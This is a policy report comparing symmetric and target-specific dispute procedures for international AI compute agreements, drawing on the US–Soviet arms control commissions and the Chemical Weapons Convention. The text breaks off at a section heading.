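# Symmetric and target-specific dispute resolution in international AI agreements

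## What the two kinds of dispute procedure are

A dispute procedure in an international agreement sets out what happens when one party believes another has broken the rules. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence would need one, and governments could design it in two ways. In a symmetric procedure, every party can accuse any other under the same rules and with the same possible consequences. In a target-specific procedure, the complaints or the consequences are aimed at a named state, a class of states, or particular firms or facilities. Evidence on how either design would work for AI is thin, because international proposals to govern computing power were still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage" in the spring, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Most of the evidence comes from older treaties on weapons and trade.

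### One accusation, stage by stage

Suppose a group of states has agreed that nobody may train an AI model using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) without declaring the training run beforehand. State A believes that state B has secretly exceeded this limit, which is called a compute threshold. A has satellite images showing unusually heavy cooling at a data centre B never listed, and a tip from an engineer who worked there. B denies the violation and says the machines were answering customers' queries with an existing model. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes nearly the same case between the United States and China. In that version, a jointly run secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and asks for access when the two don't match.

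A begins with a complaint. Even this step has a drawback, because showing the images tells B how good A's satellites are. B then has a fixed time to provide clarification, and a fair number of accusations could end there, for example if a company filed its declaration late. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, finds this pattern in most treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The parties start with consultation and move up a "ladder" of harsher steps only if the softer ones fail.

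If B's explanation doesn't satisfy A, the procedure moves to fact-finding. A may request a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a site where A suspects B of breaking the agreement. Whether B can refuse depends on the treaty (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003, *Coming to Terms with Security*). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight AI proposals, six of which include challenge inspections.

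Someone then has to make a finding, which is a decision on whether a breach occurred. Specialists disagree about who that should be. Tulliu and Schmalberger say the decision belongs to the parties, even where an international organisation has collected and analysed the data. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance mechanisms for disarmament treaties*, want an authoritative, impartial body to rule first, because the alternative is a verdict from a single government, usually an unfriendly one. Without such a body, A accuses B of cheating, B denies it, and other states believe whichever of the two they already trusted.

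A finding against B can lead to a remedy, such as extra inspections, loss of voting rights, trade sanctions or, in the extreme, force. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous evidence: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive monitoring, a temporary pause of a computing cluster, and partial penalties. Under this scheme, B could face some of these measures before being found guilty.

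In the last stage, exit, A may conclude that the agreement no longer protects it and leave, which Dunworth counts as a lawful response to another party's breach. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a four-month notice period for leaving an AI agreement. He worries that an outsider could catch up, so he argues that members should be able to leave about as fast as a rival can build a large data centre. The fastest build so far took around four months.

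Speed matters more here than these stages might suggest. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second. If 10,000 of them run at 40 per cent of that rate, they pass 10^24 operations in under three days and 10^25 in about 29, so a two-month clarification period would outlast the run. Daley argues that a regime which catches a prohibited run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information rather than a warning. A's complaint is therefore useful mainly if the procedure takes days, or if the remedy can apply to the finished model.

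### Five questions that separate the designs

Any dispute procedure can be described by answering five questions: who may complain, against whom, who decides, what remedy is available, and what the default outcome is if the deciding body cannot agree.

| Question | Symmetric procedure | Target-specific procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | Any party | Often only certain parties, or a body set up for the purpose |
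| Against whom? | Any other party | A named state, a class of states, or particular firms or facilities |
| Who decides? | A body with the same voting rules whoever stands accused | Sometimes a body where the target has no vote or can't block a decision |
| What remedy? | One list for everybody | Measures that only the target can suffer |
| What is the default outcome? | The same whoever stands accused | Sometimes tilted against the target, such as penalties that resume unless a vote stops them |

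The default outcome is easy to overlook but probably matters as much as the other four. If a tied vote in the body hearing A's complaint blocks the inspection, B needs only half the votes to avoid it. If a tied vote lets the inspection go ahead, B needs a majority. Either rule is symmetric if A would face the same one, so a symmetric procedure need not be mild.

This report uses "symmetric" and "target-specific" as analytical labels, not as settled terms of treaty law. The nearest existing terms describe whole agreements rather than their dispute clauses. *Limit to Win It* (2026), a conference paper, sorts states' competitive uses of arms control, meant to "asymmetrically advantage certain parties", into eight practices with two types of target.

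A dispute procedure can be symmetric even though each inspection has to happen somewhere, as long as any party could become the suspect. In a target-specific procedure, the negotiators choose the suspect, or the group it must come from, before anyone has made an accusation. The arrangement Dorn and Scott propose is symmetric in this sense. It gives all parties the same baseline inspections and reserves special ones for a state against which credible evidence has turned up. They propose this combination because inspectors who concentrate on suspects can be accused of discrimination, while those who treat everyone identically waste effort on the innocent.

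A procedure can be partly symmetric, because negotiators can answer each of the five questions separately. They can let both sides bring complaints but provide remedies against only one. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, either side could complain about the other, but the United Nations sanctions that might return applied only to Iran.

A procedure can also be symmetric in form but unequal in effect. One cause is unequal voting power. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the 35-seat board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology. The board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto. Another cause is unequal access to evidence. If A relies on its national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors), a party without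 satellites has the same right to complain but much less evidence to support a complaint. Tulliu and Schmalberger record this worry about multilateral treaties. Some complaints also get more attention than others. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Moscow-based analyst, argues in UNIDIR's *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes* (2020) that this happened in US–Russian arms control, where each side made complaints about the other.

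### What an AI agreement would limit, and who owns it

Proposals for AI agreements mostly try to control things that are physical or countable: specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and the training runs that use them. They use computing power as a stand-in for danger, which nobody can measure directly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that the size of a training run is "sometimes a proxy" for risk. They suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development itself, perhaps by requiring international approval of a developer's argument that its system is safe, but they find that goal hard to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood. Large training runs need thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide completely.

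Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals and find that the threshold for banning a training run varies a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Some proposals add a lower threshold, above which a run needs a licence or monitoring. The strictest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so training it again would break their ban but not the other three.

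Parties can accept a threshold and still have plenty to argue about. According to *The international settlement of disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention*, the Permanent Court of International Justice defined a dispute in 1924 as "a disagreement on a point of law or fact", and A and B could have either sort. Whether the chips were training a model is a question of fact. But if B admits to three runs at three sites, each just under the limit, which together produced one model, then A and B agree on the facts and disagree about the rule. Daley expects disputes over how to add up a distributed run like this, and over when better training methods have made the agreed number obsolete. A procedure that only sends out inspectors couldn't settle either question.

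Private firms hold most of what those inspectors would want to see. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little and get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Although states would sign the agreement, companies would keep the logs and give inspectors access, and in many cases a company would commit the breach.

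This makes it harder to decide whom to accuse. B's government may have ordered the run, tolerated it, or known nothing about it. The company that trained the model may have rented chips from another company in a third country. Baker and colleagues treat attribution as an open problem. They suggest reporting duties as a partial answer, because a cloud provider or host government should spot a violation on its own premises before an international inspector does. Under a procedure between states, A accuses B and leaves B to deal with the firm. A target-specific procedure could target the firm or the building directly.

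Chip ownership also affects how evenly a symmetric rule would burden the United States and China. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share of global AI computing power at just over 5 per cent. If every chip were equally likely to be inspected, inspectors would spend most of their time with American companies. The burden on US territory would be somewhat smaller, because these companies also run data centres abroad. Washington might think this arrangement exposes trade secrets unfairly, while Beijing might think it fair because it reflects who has the chips.

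### Where dispute resolution begins and ends

Verification is gathering and checking evidence about whether parties comply. Dispute resolution is how the parties, or a body they have authorised, turn contested evidence into a settlement or a finding. Enforcement is applying a remedy. In the example, inspectors who count chips in B's data centre are verifying, the council that decides whether the count proves a breach is resolving the dispute, and the states that then cut off chip exports to B are enforcing.

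Verification, dispute resolution and enforcement overlap, but they are worth distinguishing because an agreement can have one without the others. Dunworth prefers to see compliance and enforcement as a continuum, and a challenge inspection is both a verification technique and a step that one party takes against another in a dispute. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch an AI agreement with strong verification built into the chips and no enforcement mechanism. States would be able to respond to cheating only by retaliating on their own, probably by ceasing to comply themselves.

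AI researchers have put far more work into verification than into the other two. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the detection of a violation and leave disputes between signatories to "a separate line of research". Better sensors would not settle those disputes, and Daley observes that a cryptographic protocol can limit what a monitor learns but can't determine whom to trust with ambiguous evidence.

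### Three outcomes that can conflict

One could want a dispute procedure to end disagreements (settlement), lead states to keep the rules (compliance), and be acceptable enough that states are willing to join the agreement and stay in it.

Whether a dispute is settled is a separate question from whether a party complied. A and B might quietly agree to raise the threshold, which ends the dispute and lets the run stand. Or B might have obeyed the rules throughout and still fail to convince A.

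Finding out the truth can also expose members to spying. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. More inspections meant more assurance but also more opportunity for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and other differences remained too. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspecting. AI data centres pose the same problem more acutely, because one cluster may serve commercial customers, a laboratory's secret research and the military.

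Tough remedies are harder to judge. Dunworth describes two views of why states obey treaties. If they obey only when it benefits them, sanctions are essential. If they obey because of reputation, habit and an interest in a working international system, help and persuasion should work better than threats. Finke warns that where nobody can physically stop a great power from training a model, it complies mainly because breaking the agreement would damage its reputation, and that a state becomes more likely to cheat if it feels the terms leave it too little sovereignty. On that view, a harsher procedure could reduce compliance.

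States' incentives to join conflict most clearly under target-specific procedures. States other than the target may find these procedures attractive because they take on few risks themselves. The target has the least reason to sign, so someone will usually have to pay it, pressure it or offer it something it badly wants.

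## The US–Soviet and US–Russian treaty commissions

For about fifty years, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, took accusations of cheating on nuclear treaties to consultative commissions. These are standing bodies in which the parties discuss compliance in private and act only by agreement, which makes them about as symmetric as a dispute procedure can be. The two governments were military rivals that spied on each other constantly, so their experience is probably the nearest precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China.

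The commissions' results varied widely. In the 1970s, the first commission settled a series of complaints with little difficulty. A dispute in the 1980s over a radar in Siberia lasted six years before the Soviet Union gave in, and a dispute in the 2010s over a Russian cruise missile ended with the collapse of the treaty.

### A commission with no judge

The first of these bodies, the Standing Consultative Commission, dates from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty allowed each country defences against nuclear missiles at only two sites, later cut to one. Under Article XIII, the commission was to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The two sides could also use it to exchange information voluntarily, agree on how to destroy surplus equipment, and discuss amendments. The commission did similar work for the Interim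 Agreement of 1972, which froze the number of launchers for long-range offensive missiles. The two agreements together are known as SALT I.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains the commission's rules, an official history of the complaints, and testimony from two US commissioners. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. The commissioners took turns chairing and met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could request an extra session. Meetings were private, and the commission could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed.

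Each commission had only two parties, so a complaint by one was always against the other. There was no outside judge, and the parties didn't vote, since a vote between two members would have settled nothing. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that each government analysed the evidence and reached its own finding about the other. The two sides might then agree on a remedy, such as a better explanation or a change of practice. If they couldn't, the complainant's last resort was to leave the treaty. Deadlock therefore favoured the respondent, who could continue the disputed activity for as long as the two sides disagreed. Podvig and Woolf add that treaties without enforcement have to be robust, meaning that a party can discover a serious violation in time to respond.

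Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner in 1979, told the senators that privacy had contributed substantially to the commission's success. The Soviets would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but they reacted badly to the same accusation in public. His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, added that privacy let the commission clear up ambiguous events before outsiders concluded that the agreements were collapsing. Senator Muskie pointed out at the hearing that privacy also had a drawback, because the public heard specific charges in the press and got only general reassurance in reply.

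The commission spent a small fraction of its time on compliance and most of the rest on practical matters such as how to dismantle a launcher. According to Buchheim, complaints about each side got roughly equal time, because the Soviets insisted on raising about as many topics as they had to answer. This led to some odd complaints, such as one about 177 launchers that the United States had deactivated by the end of 1966. It had since sold some of them, and one reportedly held pesticides. Graybeal thought the Soviets were partly trying to "keep the scorecard even" and had only one legitimate concern, about shelters over American missile silos.

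### Complaints from the 1970s

These shelters covered silos for Minuteman missiles during construction and modernisation work. Until 1972 they measured 300 or 700 square feet, but from 1973 the Americans used prefabricated ones of about 2,700. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets argued that the shelters deliberately hid the silos from their satellites, which the Interim Agreement banned. The Americans replied that they were only keeping the weather out, but after discussions in the commission they cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977. The Soviets weren't satisfied and raised the matter again in late 1978 in the negotiations for the SALT II treaty, which led the Americans to stop using the shelters in May 1979.

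The United States made a more sensitive complaint about the Soviets. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from testing anti-aircraft radars "in an ABM mode", because otherwise a country could gradually turn its air defences into a missile defence. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The Soviets might have been upgrading the system, or they might have been taking measurements on a test range, which the United States had described as acceptable in 1972. When the Americans complained, the Soviets denied any forbidden testing, and soon afterwards the tracking stopped. The timing suggests that the complaint worked, although the Soviets may have just finished their tests.

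In both the shelter and SA-5 disputes, the accused government changed its conduct without admitting anything. A public finding would probably have made this harder.

The Soviets did admit a breach once. The Interim Agreement let them put missiles on additional submarines if they dismantled older launchers, and the commission's procedures gave them four months to do it. By early 1976 they had 51 launchers to dismantle. Before the Americans could complain, the Soviets acknowledged that 41 were late. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. The State Department reported that they kept both promises, but the columnist Jack Anderson claimed that they hadn't finished until October and had lied about it. Graybeal told the senators that this was the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, and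 that the Soviets had broken the dismantling timetable without exceeding the permitted number of usable launchers.

The commission did worse where the parties had never agreed on a rule. In 1972 the Americans wanted to stop the Soviets from replacing their "light" missiles with much bigger ones, but the Soviets refused to accept a definition of a heavy missile, so the Americans issued a statement with their own. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19, which was too big to count as light under the American definition but legal under the agreement. The commission discussed the issue in 1975 without resolving it, and it passed to the SALT II negotiators, who drew the line between light and heavy missiles at the size of the SS-19. In the previous section's terms, this was a disagreement about law, and a commission that acts only by agreement can't settle one unless the parties are willing to write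 the missing rule.

All this comes from US officials at a time when President Carter wanted the Senate to ratify SALT II, so they had good reason to present the commission as a success. Buchheim made the very broad written claim that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the questionable practice or new information had allayed the American concern. Still, the detailed history includes complaints that did not end neatly, and American concessions as well as Soviet ones.

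### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 a US satellite found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The ABM Treaty required any new early-warning radar to be on the edge of the country and face outward. An inland radar could track incoming warheads over the country's own territory and guide interceptors towards them. Such radars also took longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, so one in the wrong place might be the first sign that a country planned to break out of the treaty.

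The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviets seem to have chosen the site for convenience. They said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and they proposed a reading of "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk.

American officials called the radar the most threatening Soviet violation in a decade, because it could direct a nationwide missile defence. Podvig and Woolf disagree, writing that the Soviets clearly built it for early warning and that it was unsuitable for managing a battle against incoming missiles. But they think the United States was right to take the violation seriously, because a government that ignored a plain rule about radars might be ignoring others. President Reagan had just announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for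 a national missile defence that was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty, and the accusation of Soviet cheating also gave his administration an argument against its critics.

The United States raised the radar in the commission in 1983 and kept raising it. The Soviets denied the charge for years, but their delegates eventually had to concede that the radar would be poorly suited to tracking objects in space, which undermined their main defence. Podvig and Woolf think the discussions also gave both sides a common understanding of what the dispute was about, even while they disagreed on whether the radar was a violation. That seems to be roughly all the commission achieved, as it didn't produce an agreed finding or a remedy.

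Most of the progress came from outside the commission. In 1987 the Soviets stopped work on the radar and let three members of the US Congress visit the site. The visitors largely agreed that it would make a poor battle-management radar. They also said its location and direction conflicted with the treaty, and they doubted the Soviet claim that it was for tracking objects in space.

In November 1987 six senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, set out options for giving up the Krasnoyarsk radar in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987). The United States had put a new radar into service at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in Britain, and the Soviets considered both illegal because they lay outside American territory. The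 officials preferred a trade in which both sides would mothball the disputed radars and drop their complaints. As a last resort, the Soviets could remove the equipment from Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

The same memorandum shows that these officials wanted to keep the lesser American accusations, such as the one about mobile radars, out of the coming summit and leave them to the commission, whereas Krasnoyarsk had become a matter for heads of government.

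Reagan instructed the US delegation to the 1988 treaty review conference to demand that the Soviets demolish the radar's buildings and blow up the foundations. His instructions are in *National Security Decision Directive 313*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The delegates were to reject any exchange for Thule and Fylingdales, and any offer to remove only the equipment. They were also to avoid technical discussions and to say that a second session of the commission that year was unnecessary. If the Soviets refused to dismantle the radar, the delegates were to warn that the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify ending a treaty.

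The conference ended without agreement. The United States said that new nuclear arms treaties would be "impossible" until the Soviets dismantled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Pentagon, the CIA and the arms control agency favoured declaring a material breach. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it, arguing that the United States had no forbidden project it wanted to start, whereas the Soviets could build a national missile defence fairly quickly if the treaty ended.

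In September 1989 President Gorbachev wrote to President Bush and agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Soviet Union admitted the violation and returned to compliance. Podvig and Woolf attribute the concession mainly to the Soviets' interest in other arms control agreements. They had signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and were well advanced in negotiating START, a treaty to cut long-range ones. US officials had told them that the Senate was unlikely to accept START while the radar dispute remained open.

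Dmitry Stefanovich, in his reply to Podvig and Woolf for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, puts more weight on SDI. He says one of the main Soviet reasons for dismantling the radar was to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty, since an American withdrawal would have allowed a national missile defence. The 1987 memorandum, which planned to trade the radar, supports him because the only exchange it treated as acceptable was a ten-year pledge to stay in the treaty. The two explanations are compatible, and in both the Soviets gave up a radar to protect treaties they valued more. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, as the treaty allowed.

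Graybeal had warned in 1979 against making one complaint's settlement depend on another's, because he thought each should be judged on its merits. The Soviets tried and failed to link the Krasnoyarsk dispute to Thule and Fylingdales. The Americans linked the dispute to START, which the Soviets wanted, and this seems to have worked.

### Was the commission only good for ambiguities?

Many people in the Reagan administration wanted to scrap the commission. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities", whereas the problem was violations. He also argued that the Carter administration had resolved its concerns by accepting what the Soviets had already done.

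Perle's criticism has some merit. More discussion won't change the mind of a government that has deliberately broken a rule and intends to keep breaking it. The SS-19 also partly fits his second charge, since the Americans complained about the missile and then agreed to a limit that allowed it. But the missile contradicted only an American statement that the Soviets had never agreed to, so the United States gave up a preference rather than a treaty right.

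The commission's defenders had made their case before Perle spoke. The Carter administration admitted that the Soviets had exploited ambiguities, but said that either the Soviets had stopped the activities in question or later information had explained them. Graybeal pointed out that Article XIII covered both compliance and ambiguous situations, and that the commission had discussed both. His best evidence is the Soviets' late dismantling in 1976. They acknowledged the breach and agreed to a new deadline, with a restriction on their submarines until they met it.

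Perle's distinction is also hard to apply when a government has to decide what to do. When the Americans first saw the SA-5 radar tracking missiles, they couldn't tell whether the tracking was part of an illegal upgrade or a measurement on a test range. They would have needed a forum to ask about it in either case.

The evidence supports a narrower version of Perle's complaint. In the 1970s, the Soviets gave way on matters that were easy to change. The Krasnoyarsk radar was expensive and embarrassing, and the commission on its own couldn't make them dismantle it. But Perle's side didn't have a better procedure to offer. The legal alternative was to declare a material breach. The administration studied and threatened this, but the Joint Chiefs thought it would leave the United States worse off.

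### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its consultative commission was the Special Verification Commission. The two countries finished destroying these missiles in 1991 and inspected each other's sites until May 2001. After that, they had to rely on national technical means.

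The United States first told Russia in 2013 that it had concerns about a new missile. It publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and President Obama wrote to President Putin about it. The Special Verification Commission didn't meet to discuss the matter until late 2016. Washington publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 in late 2017 and explained the alleged violation in November 2018.

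The treaty allowed Russia to test sea-launched and air-launched cruise missiles at long range, even from a fixed launcher on land, but not to test or deploy the same missiles on a mobile ground launcher afterwards. The Americans agreed that Russia had never fired the 9M729 beyond 500 kilometres from its mobile launcher, but said it had earlier fired the missile much farther from a fixed one. Russia apparently replied that the missile in these earlier tests was a different model.

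The dispute therefore depended on whether the two missiles were the same. Podvig and Woolf believe that the United States had convincing evidence that they were. It shared this evidence with some NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public. In 1979 Graybeal said he knew of no case in which protecting intelligence sources had prevented the United States from explaining and defending a complaint. The 9M729 comes close to being such a case. The Americans insisted that they had told Russia enough to identify the missile, and Podvig and Woolf think it virtually certain that Russia could. But Russia could identify the missile without knowing what the Americans could prove about it.

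Russia, in turn, said that the treaty banned armed American drones and the target missiles used in American missile-defence tests. It also objected to the United States installing the Mk-41 launcher on land for missile defence, because the US Navy uses the same launcher to fire cruise missiles at sea and the land version could presumably fire them too. The United States denied that any of these broke the treaty.

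Stefanovich objects to treating these complaints as a scorecard exercise like the one over the 177 old launchers, because some of them were much older than the American charge. Russia complained about the target missiles in 1999 and raised drones in the Special Verification Commission in the early 2000s. Podvig and Woolf also note these early dates. The commission then didn't meet between 2003 and 2016, which Russia blames on American reluctance to discuss its concerns. Stefanovich also points out that soon after the treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the Mk-41 type. The test supports Russia's claim about what such a launcher could do, but it doesn't show that the ones already on land had been fitted to do it.

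The Obama administration said it wanted Russia back in compliance. It apparently required Russia first to admit the violation, even as an inadvertent one, and then to commit to corrective action. Russia refused, claiming that it didn't know the details of the charge and so didn't know what action would satisfy the Americans. In December 2018 the Trump administration declared Russia in material breach. It gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Russia had for years proposed talks about the American weapons it objected to, but by February it was demanding that the United States eliminate all of them.

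### New START and the empty chair

New START, which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission on the same pattern. It stopped functioning before the treaty expired in February 2026. The two sides had suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and then couldn't agree on how to resume them, the sort of practical problem that earlier commissions had often solved. But the commission held its last session in October 2021, and Russia called off the next one, due to start in Cairo in late November 2022. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine.

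In practice, a commission that acts only by agreement can meet only when its parties are willing. The Standing Consultative Commission's founding document required at least two sessions a year and an extra one whenever either commissioner asked, but nobody could compel attendance. The United States tried to skip a session in 1988, and the INF commission did not meet for thirteen years. Russia's absence from Cairo differed mainly in that Russia was turning away from the whole treaty. Under an AI agreement, a respondent that wants to avoid an awkward question about its data centres can skip a meeting more easily and less conspicuously than it can leave the agreement.

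### Do both sides have to want a way out?

Podvig and Woolf conclude that these commissions work best when both parties want to avoid a political dispute and are willing to cooperate on a solution. Technical work can give leaders more options, but the outcome depends on whether they still see arms control as a way to deal with their security problems.

START prohibited either side from adding warheads to an existing type of missile, or from evading this rule by renaming an old missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. Normally this would have been a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise couldn't have. The United States apparently decided not to pursue it. New types were supposed to have visible differences that inspectors could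 check, and the RS-24 had none, so START's commission agreed that Russia would mark the launcher with paint or something similar and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container.

This settled the issue completely, without a formal complaint, but it looks much worse when judged by compliance. Two parties who both want to avoid a quarrel can agree to overlook a breach, and a commission with only two members has nobody else to object. An AI agreement with more members might make this harder, if the others could see what the two had agreed.

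Podvig and Woolf's conclusion can become circular if we infer whether both sides wanted a way out from whether they settled the dispute. Testing it requires evidence of what the parties wanted before they knew how the dispute would end. Some evidence of this kind exists for Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet memorandum shows that senior officials were considering dismantlement almost two years before Gorbachev agreed to it, and the split in Washington shows that powerful parts of the US government wanted to keep the treaty.

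The evidence on the 9M729 is weaker. Podvig and Woolf say that Russia had expressed reservations about the INF Treaty in the past and that the Trump administration was sceptical of it, so neither was in a position to defend it. Stefanovich answers that abandoning the treaty was never Russia's official position. He says Russia looked for a technical solution until early 2019 and the Americans showed little interest. He relies heavily on Russian government statements, which are poor evidence of what Russia privately wanted. But even if he is right, his account is consistent with the claim that a settlement requires both sides to want one, because he is arguing that the United States didn't. He also says that none of his points seems to affect the central conclusions of Podvig and Woolf's paper.

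Podvig and Woolf also chose three cases in which Moscow was the suspected party. They acknowledge this and say that their conclusions would apply to Soviet and Russian complaints too, but they don't work through one. The Soviet complaint about the American radars at Thule and Fylingdales would have been a good test. They grant that it appeared to have some technical merit, yet it never became as prominent as the Krasnoyarsk dispute, and Stefanovich thinks it deserved more attention. The Soviets gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar without getting the trade they had proposed. Both sides had the same right to complain, but the Americans were more willing to let the ABM Treaty go, so their threats were more effective. The symmetric procedure therefore favored Washington in this case, although the Minuteman shelters show that it didn't always do so.

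When withdrawal is the only real remedy, the complainant has leverage only if the respondent strongly wants to keep the treaty. This helps explain why the same design produced a result over Krasnoyarsk but failed over the 9M729. In 1989 the Soviets feared SDI and wanted START. By 2018 the Americans had much less to threaten Russia with, because Russia had its own doubts about the INF Treaty and bilateral arms control talks had largely stalled.

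The cases differed in evidence as well as motive. The Krasnoyarsk radar was ten storeys tall and couldn't be moved. Satellites could photograph it, members of Congress could walk around it, and anyone with a map could check whether it stood near a border. The Americans could also say exactly what would satisfy them, down to the foundations. In the 9M729 case, the decisive events were missile tests that had already happened. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range capability rather vaguely, and the right to inspect had lapsed twelve years before the Americans first complained. Better political relations would have helped, but the two sides would still have lacked an agreed way to establish whether the missiles were the same.

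An AI agreement would probably produce disputes of both kinds. An undeclared data centre is a large, fixed object like the radar, and a commission could plausibly get the parties to agree on what it is. A claim that a past training run exceeded the compute threshold is closer to the missile dispute. The run is over, the chips may now be used for something else, and the complainant's best evidence may come from an informant it can't expose. For disputes like this, the parties would need to settle in advance which records each side must keep and who may examine them, because a party has little reason to agree to this once it has been accused.

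## The Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria

The US–Soviet commissions could act only when both governments agreed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned the production, possession and use of chemical weapons since 1997, a large enough majority of the 193 parties can penalise a member. Any party can accuse any other on the same terms, and none has a veto. In 2021 a majority penalised Syria, which became the first member to lose its voting rights as a punishment.

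The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All parties sit in its Conference, with one vote each. The Conference elects a 41-member Executive Council. Council seats are divided by region, and some go as a rule to states with large chemical industries. The inspectors belong to a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. The treaty text published by the OPCW requires the Conference to seek consensus on matters of substance. If consensus fails, the Conference can decide after a 24-hour delay by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. The Council normally needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes.

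### Questions and inspections under Article IX

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a party that suspects another should, where possible, first ask it for an explanation, and the other party must reply within ten days. The complainant can also send its question through the Council, which must forward it within 24 hours, and the respondent again has ten days to reply. If the answer is inadequate, the complainant can ask for a better one, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the evidence. After 60 days, or sooner if the matter is urgent, the complainant can ask for a special session of the whole Conference, which needs the support of a third of the members. A party that hears rumours about itself can ask the Council to help clear them up.

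A party can request a challenge inspection without taking any of these steps first, at any time and at any place under another party's control. The Director-General must notify the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its point of entry. That state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and propose alternatives to full access, but it can't refuse the inspection. It can refuse to admit an observer sent by the complainant, but the inspectors then record the refusal in their report. The Council reviews the report and considers whether a breach occurred and whether the complainant abused its right to request an inspection. If the complainant did, it may have to pay part of the cost.

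The Council can stop a challenge inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the complainant nor the respondent may take part in the decision.

If an inspection instead needed the Council's usual two-thirds majority, the complainant would have to find 28 votes, and 14 members could stop the inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Under the actual rule, the respondent needs 31 members to vote to stop the inspection within half a day, so any member that abstains, stays away or is still waiting for instructions from its capital helps the complainant. Eleven such members are enough for the inspection to go ahead, or nine if both parties to the dispute sit on the Council, because those two can't vote.

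Either rule would be symmetric, but the actual one reverses the default outcome of the US–Soviet commissions, because a deadlock sends in the inspectors.

### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

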